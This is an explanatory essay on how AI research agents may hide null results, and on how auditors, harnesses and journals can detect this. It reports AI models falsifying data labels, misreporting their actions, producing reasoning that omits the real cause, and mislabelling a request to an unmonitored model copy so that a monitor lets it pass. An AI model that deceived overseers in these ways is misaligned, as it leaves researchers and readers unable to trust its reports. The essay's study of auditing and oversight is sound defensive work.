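Before correcting for selective reporting, a reader has to decide which analyses count as attempts. Suppose the log of the invented tutoring study contains one more analysis, in which pupils with the app scored 0.4 points lower (p = 0.71). Right after it, the agent wrote: "Debugging only, ignore. Duplicate pupil IDs." The reader can leave this analysis out of the count if the agent would have discarded it whatever the result, but not if the agent would have kept it with a p-value of 0.03. The log shows that the agent had seen the p-value when it wrote the note, but the note is the only evidence of why it discarded the analysis.

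### Records and testimony

A log mixes records of what happened with the agent's own account of it:

| Item in the log | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Command | This code ran at this time | Why the agent ran it |
| Output | The program returned this text | Whether the text comes from a real calculation |
| Saved file | The file had these contents at this time | Whether the agent calculated them or typed them in |
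| Chain of thought | The model wrote this before it acted | Whether it mentions what drove the choice |
| Comment or label, such as "debugging only" | The agent wrote it at this time | Whether it is true |

An agent can write "p = 0.04" into a results file without running any test, and the harness will save that file like any other, so an auditor has to trace the number to the code that calculated it.

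An auditor can also check many of the stated reasons. If the saved data contain 240 rows and 240 different pupil IDs, the note about duplicates is false. If there are duplicates, the auditor can remove them and repeat the analysis. The auditor should also look for duplicates in the analysis that the agent kept.

This last check is necessary because an agent can select results even when every reason it gives is true. People tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, and an agent may do the same. Suppose it runs 200 analyses of an app that has no effect, and half contain a serious bug that doesn't change the chance of significance. About 10 come out significant and 190 don't. If the agent looks for bugs only in the 190, it will discard 95 of them and keep all 10 significant ones. The share of significant results rises from 5% to 9.5%, although every discarded analysis had a bug.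 If only a tenth of the analyses had bugs, the share would rise to 5.5%.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real cause

The chain of thought seems the obvious place to look for the agent's reason. Researchers call it faithful if it includes what influenced the model's choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a test for this. OpenAI changes one thing in a task, such as by adding a hint, and checks whether the model's answers shift. A second model reads only the reasoning and judges whether the change influenced the answer.

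GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's in most of OpenAI's tests. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but the reasoning contained a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, so an auditor should compare the reasoning with the final answer and not assume that the reasoning is the more candid account.

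An investigator could test discarded analyses in the same way. For the tutoring study, they would copy the transcript up to the point where the result came back, change only the p-value from 0.71 to 0.03, and let the agent continue 100 times from each version. Both versions would contain the duplicate IDs. If the agent discarded the analysis 60 times with the null result and 20 times with the significant one, the result influenced the decision, even if the agent blamed the duplicates every time. Luo and colleagues ran this kind of test for an automatic scoring step when they reversed the test scores. The comparisons of Astra with Sol mostly concern other tasks, such as coding and health questions, so they don't show how often Astra would misstate why it discarded an experiment.

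Most of the decline from Sol to Astra came from shorter reasoning. Astra left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often, and much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. Wording also contributed. In coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more openly said it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but in a research log, a phrase like "cleaned the sample" could describe either a repair or an exclusion that improved the p-value.

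OpenAI also measured whether models can shape their reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented models' poor control as reassuring. Astra's results weaken that reassurance. When its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed 60.9% of such instructions, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The test measures ability and gives little evidence of how often Astra would shape its reasoning without being told to.

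OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. It concluded that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. This is reassuring about elaborate sabotage but less so about selective reporting, because ignoring a null result takes a single decision, which a capable model can probably make without writing anything down.

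Future models may write down even less. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, in which the model processes text repeatedly through the same layers before producing the next word. They worried mainly that other companies might extend the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

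### What training can teach a model to leave out

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In 2025, OpenAI found that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning and actions was very good at catching attempts to cheat on programming tests. But when OpenAI penalised the model for thoughts that revealed its cheating, the model learned to leave them out and often kept cheating.

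The same could happen if a developer rewarded research agents for passing audits. Suppose an agent sometimes writes "dropped because p = 0.71" and sometimes "dropped, debugging only". If the auditor flags only the first note, training will make the second more common, and the null results will still be missing from the reports. Trying several prompts and keeping the one with the fewest audit flags has a similar but weaker effect, even without training.

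Anthropic and OpenAI have both since found that they accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the software that calculated its rewards. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader at OpenAI scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

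OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and its general measure of how well monitors can read the model stayed fairly constant. The review accepts that serious damage is unlikely. But training runs are so large that an influence too weak to detect in the grader could still change what the model writes. The model could also learn to omit one rare kind of statement, such as the reviewer's example of mentioning misaligned goals, without affecting the general measure. An admission that the agent dropped an analysis because of its result might disappear in the same way, though nobody has shown that this happened.

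Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not keep training from changing it. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a model trained on text from an earlier one may inherit its habits. Astra gives some reason to take this seriously. Its control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure came from grading the chain of thought directly. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

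The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports on guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, which say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines describe good practice for reinforcement learning and do not cover a model's later use. They don't prove that every grader in Astra's training complied. OpenAI's statement that it is "fairly confident" is more direct evidence on that point, but outsiders cannot verify it.

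### Reasoning that the provider withholds

A research team can log only what the model provider sends back. If the provider returns a summary of the model's reasoning, the summary may omit the half-sentence in which the model reacted to a p-value. If the provider returns no reasoning, a reader can't tell from the log whether the model reasoned before it acted.

Even specialist evaluators don't always get access to a model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days to examine Astra before its release and could see its chain of thought on two of those days. It couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5 when comparing how often the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested.

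A log should record whether the reasoning for each model call is complete, summarised or missing. An auditor's error rates should also be measured again for each kind of log, because an auditor tested on full reasoning may do worse with summaries.

Outside assessors may soon be able to report more on what the withheld text contains. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an agreement of November 2026 under which six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Their work will include testing whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The work could show how far to trust a model's reasoning in general, but it won't show why an agent dropped an analysis in a particular study.

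### How much evidence there is of deliberate hiding

Research agents leave out unfavourable results, and some have knowingly misreported their work. The evidence that they deliberately hide unfavourable runs is much weaker, and nobody has established that they do.

The closest case to an agent deliberately hiding failed runs is InnovationEval, in which agents knew that they were submitting only their best results but disclosed little or nothing about it. They may not have intended to mislead readers, since an agent may consider such selection normal practice or too minor to mention. Some coding agents knowingly filled gaps in a replication with published numbers, but they were inventing a success rather than hiding a failed run.

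Apollo found clearer falsification in a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When answering follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs whose prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, compared with about 34 cases expected at the earlier rate. This suggests that the falsification depended on what the model took to be at stake, so the rates may not apply to an ordinary null result. Apollo also cautions that Astra's low rate is weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

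Newer models won't necessarily be more honest about their work. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company decided not to release. The safety head said the model had not always told users truthfully which actions it had taken. That would be a serious fault in a research agent, but the interview doesn't cover how often this happened or whether it involved dropped experiments.

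Other studies suggest carelessness rather than intent. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that their agents deliberately chose favourable metrics, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of hidden experiments in the logs they read. But investigators often judge intent partly from the agent's own words, so an agent that concealed a result and left its reason out of the chain of thought would look careless. As models write down less of their reasoning, a clean transcript becomes weaker evidence of honest intent.

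An experimenter could tell some agents that a reader will see the full log and others that the reader will see only the report. Agents that deliberately hide null results should report more of them in the first group, while careless agents should be less affected. But the warning might also remind careless agents to be thorough, so a difference between the groups would not prove deliberate concealment.

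Forking paths can invalidate a p-value without any deliberate search, so the agent's intent doesn't matter for correcting it, though it does affect which safeguards to choose. If an agent carelessly leaves an analysis out of its report, an auditor can still find it in the log. An agent that wanted to conceal something, however, would have reason to adapt to whatever the auditor reads.

### Relying less on the agent's word

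OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from Astra's results that auditors need methods beyond examining the chain of thought. The simplest such method is to judge the agent by the code it executed. In a test where OpenAI told Astra to secretly carry out sabotage alongside a normal coding task, monitors that saw the model's actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that saw the whole transcript missed almost none of the sabotage.

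Labels can still mislead a monitor that sees everything. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model while doing genuine benchmark work, and described the change as a narrow, permitted test. The monitor accepted the description and did not flag it. An auditor of research logs could guard against this by removing comments and labels, classifying each analysis from its code and output, and only then reading the agent's explanation. The auditor would see that the 0.71 came from a complete analysis of the real scores, whatever the agent called it. The code still wouldn't show why the agent discarded it. OpenAI says of poor performance in general that you often can't tell from actions alone whether a mistake was honest or deliberate.

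The harness could address motive more directly by asking for the agent's reason before showing it the result. It could run each analysis but at first return only technical checks, such as the number of rows, duplicate IDs, missing scores and error messages. The agent would then accept or reject the analysis and give a reason before the harness released the estimate and p-value. If the agent rejected the analysis, the harness would store the hidden result for the auditor. The agent in the tutoring study would have had to reject the analysis for its duplicate IDs before learning that the p-value was 0.71.

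This requires a gatekeeper, because an agent that already holds the test scores can compute the result another way. It also can't cover every bug. For example, an estimate that the app raised scores by 900 points on a 100-point test reveals an error that the row counts may not. The rules should allow the agent to reject a run late for such a bug, but the harness should mark the rejection as made after the result, and readers should count the run as an attempt unless the auditor confirms the bug. The same rule has to apply to the people in charge, because the agent's early reasons don't protect the study if a team member can watch the results come in and stop a disappointing run.

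The replay correction makes almost no use of the agent's stated reasons, and it exposed selection by a model that had claimed to show restraint. But it still relies on the agent's description of which analysis it ran, and it misses runs that a person discards.

Future logs will be more useful if developers don't reward a model for its audit results, because training is then less likely to teach it what auditors overlook. To check whether the chain of thought has been accidentally exposed to the reward process, Redwood Research suggests taking a sample of training attempts, changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes. If 8% of attempts are exposed, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one (1 − 0.92^100 is over 99.9%). An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one attempt in 10,000, and a sample of 100 would miss an error that rare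 about 99% of the time.

The check can't rule out changes that come from rewarding the final report. If graders prefer reports with clear positive findings, a model may learn to leave out null results even though no grader sees its reasoning or an audit. Research teams can't run the check themselves because they have no access to the provider's training. They can look up whether the provider has measured how well monitors can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures this during training and before release. If the figures have worsened, as they did with Astra, an auditor should give the agent's explanations less weight and count more of its discarded analyses as attempts.

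## Getting logs and null results released and read

In the invented tutoring study, the team could log all 40 runs in full and keep the logs on a private server. Readers would still see one paper with a p-value of 0.04 and nothing of the other 39 runs. For the logs to reveal those runs, somebody has to be able to demand them, the team has to hand them over, and an editor or reader has to act on what they contain.

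Few teams will release their logs voluntarily. Suppose two teams submit the same finding, one with a log of 40 runs and the other with no log. A referee will probably discount the first result and may accept the second, even if the second team also ran 40. When release is optional, the teams with the most flattering logs have the most reason to publish them, so published logs become a biased sample, just as published studies are. If every submission must include a log, teams that disclose their runs are no longer at a disadvantage.

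### What conferences and journals ask for

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code, and audit what they receive. They also ask developers to make their systems log every step and to release the logs with each paper. They wrote in 2025 that journals and conferences judged mainly the final paper and occasionally the code. At the time, AI systems for reviewing papers read only the paper.

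Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) describes the first open conference at which AI systems were both the primary authors and the reviewers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, the conference received 315 submissions. AI reviewers cut these to 80, and human reviewers helped the organisers choose the final 48. Anyone can read the submissions and their reviews online, so an outsider can count the papers that the conference rejected, but not the studies that teams ran and never submitted.

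Authors at Agents4Science also had to fill in a checklist of what humans contributed at each stage. The checklist is useful, but it is the authors' own account and can't replace a log.

A venue's logging policy is only encouragement if editors send papers without logs out for review, even if the policy uses the word "must". The medical journals that Goldacre and colleagues checked had all endorsed reporting guidelines, but some refused to print letters about papers that broke those guidelines. The policy also has to cover every run, not only the submitted one.

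### An archive of 936 studies by agents

A much larger release came from alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories carried out 936 studies there. People chose the broad themes and set the budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that the organisers have since published the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and the agents' messages to each other. The article does not mention transcripts of the runs.

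An outsider can use that archive to count the published studies, the claims that agents publicly retracted, and the null results they chose to write up. But counting the analyses that an agent tried and never mentioned requires transcripts.

Times Higher Education reports that agents formed groups in which it was common to acknowledge negative findings as often as positive ones. This describes a habit in those groups rather than a count of negative findings across all 936 studies. Someone could count them by checking whether each manuscript supports its first hypothesis, as Scheel and colleagues did for psychology papers, but they would also need to know how many studies the agents started. The organisers report 936 agents and 936 studies, typically one per agent, so either nearly every agent published or the total leaves out the agents that didn't. The laboratories also self-reported how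 much people intervened, so a person may have stopped some disappointing studies early.

When reviewers read only the manuscripts, agents frequently overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code. In the final week, one laboratory launched the Journal of Agent Research, whose AI reviewers also ran the authors' code on the original data and caught flaws that reviewers had missed when they read only the text. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that when reviewers followed up important criticisms by rerunning the code and checking the data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already drawn serious criticism, so the rate among all 936 studies is probably lower.

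Two AI judges had given 202 of the studies an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for similar preprints by people. The judges apparently worked from the text, so the scores are weak evidence that the code did what the manuscripts described. A conference that required code but never ran it would have the same weakness. Fujimura built a check into the research process, in which a reviewer from another family of models reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

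### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

OpenAI then said in September that it had solved more than 100 other problems, without publishing the proofs. Nine academics, most of them mathematicians, set up an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) and asked the mathematical community how AI companies should release such results. More than 600 people replied. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a company releasing many results at once also report how many problems of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed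 to solve and how it chose the problems.

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, roughly 4,000 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company did not name the model.

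| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | The number of problems posed, about 4,000 |
| The name of the model | No name |
| The prompts | No prompts |
| A chain of thought for each result, in summary if necessary | Summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| The time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
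| Deposit in a repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository, while OpenAI looks at community-hosted alternatives |

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not the model's success rate. A family can contain several results or several proofs of the same result. OpenAI published only what it judged significant, so when a problem is missing from the release, readers can't tell whether the model failed to solve it or solved it without producing anything OpenAI thought worth releasing. Some proofs that no computer has checked may also be wrong.

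The three-hour average has a similar problem, because it covers published results and leaves out the failures. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results.

The number of problems also differs from the number of attempts. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can replicate the results with the model. Checking full logs against OpenAI's own computing records would be another way to verify the claim, and OpenAI would not have to release the model first.

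AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any AI company, so it cannot enforce its recommendations. Even so, OpenAI published a denominator in October that it had left out in the summer, which suggests that an organised public request can have some effect. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that later in October OpenAI announced it would open the raw data behind three newer results to independent review. That would be more useful if the data included the failed attempts.

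### Reasons to keep a log private

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that tech companies often keep key details private. He cited AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, whose methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year after the company announced its results.

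Academics may also become more secretive. Willison quotes Terence Tao's warning that incentives may now discourage mathematicians from sharing promising research directions. A log contains many such directions, because it includes every approach the agent started and dropped. A rival with a good research agent could take up the best of them within hours.

Some logs also contain material that would harm other people if released. The tutoring agent may have printed a few rows of data to check them, and each row would hold a child's scores and attendance. An agent that tests computer security may log a working attack even if the paper describes it only in general terms.

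Finding and removing such material by hand would take one person about 270 hours for 40 transcripts of 800 steps each, at 30 seconds a step. Software can find names and pupil numbers much faster, but somebody still has to look for what it missed. Storing the transcripts is a minor expense compared with this labor.

These obstacles don't always prevent release. Kirgis and colleagues published their agents' logs and code repositories along with the expert reviews. Their agents worked on machine-learning questions, so the logs probably contained little private data to remove, and the researchers had no product to protect.

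A team that can't publish its log can still deposit an encrypted copy with an archive when it submits the paper. The journal would print the copy's hash. The archive would open the log if the journal drew the paper for a random audit or a reader made a specific complaint. The archive should test the key on the day of deposit, because a team under investigation might otherwise claim to have lost it.

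Somebody has to read an opened log without publishing the confidential information in it. An auditor could do this in confidence and report only whether the paper accounts for every run. The journal should choose the auditor, since a team that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. As in Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, the team should be able to remove confidential information from the auditor's report, but not unfavourable findings.

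The least a team can disclose is the number of runs. If readers knew that the tutoring team started 40 runs, they could apply the Bonferroni correction, which would raise the p-value from 0.04 to 1. A table with one line per run would allow a fairer judgement, because it would show whether the reported estimate of 2.5 points was the largest of the 40 or close to the middle.

| What the team releases | What outsiders can do | What they still have to trust |
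|---|---|---|
| The number of runs | Correct the p-value for the worst case | That the number is right |
| One line per run, with its result | Compare the reported result with the others | That the lines match the logs |
| The same table, and a sealed log for an auditor | Rely on an outsider's check of the table | The auditor |
| The full log | Audit it themselves and replay the agent | That the log is complete |

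Reporting one line per run seems a reasonable minimum for every paper. The line doesn't have to include prompts, code or pupils' records, and software can produce most of it. A company may still object if the line reveals that its product didn't work, but such results are the ones that usually go unpublished, so journals should not make an exception for them.

### Turning a null result into a report

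Suppose the tutoring team releases its full log. Two years later, someone combining all the studies of tutoring apps searches the databases for titles and abstracts. They will find the paper about regular attenders, but they won't find a null result at step 3 of a transcript. It needs a short report of its own, which could be as brief as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the tutoring app raise average test scores? |
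| Data | 240 pupils, half with the app |
| Analysis | Difference in scores, adjusted for last year's score |
| Result | 1.3 points higher with the app, 95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.3, p = 0.21 |
| Planned before anyone saw the scores? | No |
| Source | Run 9, step 3 |

The confidence interval is the most important entry. It includes both zero and an improvement of three points, which a school might consider worth paying for. An agent that reported this result as "the app does not work" would overstate it, as the agents on alphaXiv often did with their null findings. A study of 24,000 pupils with the same spread of scores would have an interval a tenth as wide, so a null result from it would be much more informative.

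An agent can draft such a report in minutes, and the harness can fill in the numbers. This saves researchers the work of writing, but many of the TESS researchers left their null results unwritten because they expected nobody to publish them. A repository that accepts any report in the right format would remove that reason. The funder is well placed to require these reports because it could withhold the last payment until every question on the project's list of runs has one.

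The repository would need a rule about duplicates. Forty runs on the same 240 pupils should lead to one report that gives the range of results. If each run had its own report, someone combining the studies could count the same pupils 40 times.

The volume of material would also be a problem. Experts have had trouble checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts because of their number and complexity. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes a group that called the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. Null results in a fixed format would be easier to handle, since most readers would only search them for one question at a time.

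### Null results that come from a failed attempt

A method may fail because the idea is wrong or because the agent tested it badly. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but AI as Normal Technology reports that the agents soon rejected these directions based on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets on the first of six days and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Recording these rejections in a database as null results would discourage other people from trying ideas that nobody had properly tested.

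One of the agents also drew too general a conclusion from its failures. It was looking for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed, and the few signals it tried from inside the model failed. Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar a* (2026) quotes Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, who objected that the agent had concluded from a few failed signals that no usable signal existed. The log would support a report that these signals failed in these tests.

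A positive control, a test on data with a known effect, can detect some failures of this kind. For the tutoring study, the harness could add three points to the score of every pupil who had the app and run the same code again. In an ordinary regression, the estimate should rise by exactly three points, from 1.3 to 4.3. If it stays at 1.3, the code is probably reading the wrong column or an old copy of the file. In machine learning, the agent could first reproduce a published result with the same setup.

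Readers need the log to judge whether the data were unsuitable or the agent gave up too early, because a positive control won't reveal either problem. The log records how long the agent spent on the idea and what data it used, so the short report should link to the relevant part, or to the sealed copy if the team can't publish the log.

### Systems that learn from the published record

Research agents also read the literature, both in training and when they look up earlier work. Chauhan argues in *Dead Science Walking* that they will therefore inherit the literature's shortage of null results and make it worse. Chauhan measures the shortage with a "null result gap" and estimates this gap at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology.

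Chauhan argues that the bias grows across a three-stage pipeline. An agent retrieves earlier papers, which mostly report positive results, and generates a hypothesis from them. An automated evaluator with the same bias then judges the result. Chauhan estimates that such a pipeline can amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18. If the three stages contributed equally and their effects multiplied, each would add about 30%.

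The 2.18 rests on what Chauhan calls "first-order estimates", so it is best treated as a rough guess. It depends on every stage pushing in the same direction and on no stage correcting an earlier one. An evaluator that reran the code, as the reviewers for the agents' journal did, might reduce the bias instead of adding to it. The factor also can't be applied to the gap as if the gap were a percentage, since 0.60 × 2.18 is 1.31, which is more than 100%. Chauhan reports that the conclusion holds with more conservative multipliers, but an experiment would be more convincing. An investigator could give the same agent two collections of papers, one with the null results and one without, and compare how often it proposes ideas that have already failed.

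Chauhan recommends building databases of null results for AI systems to learn from, and requiring developers to disclose what literature they trained on. Logs could supply such a database with far more null results than people have written up. But if a third of the entries came from broken code, a model trained on them would learn to avoid methods that work. Each entry should record whether the analysis passed a positive control, so that developers can exclude those that didn't.
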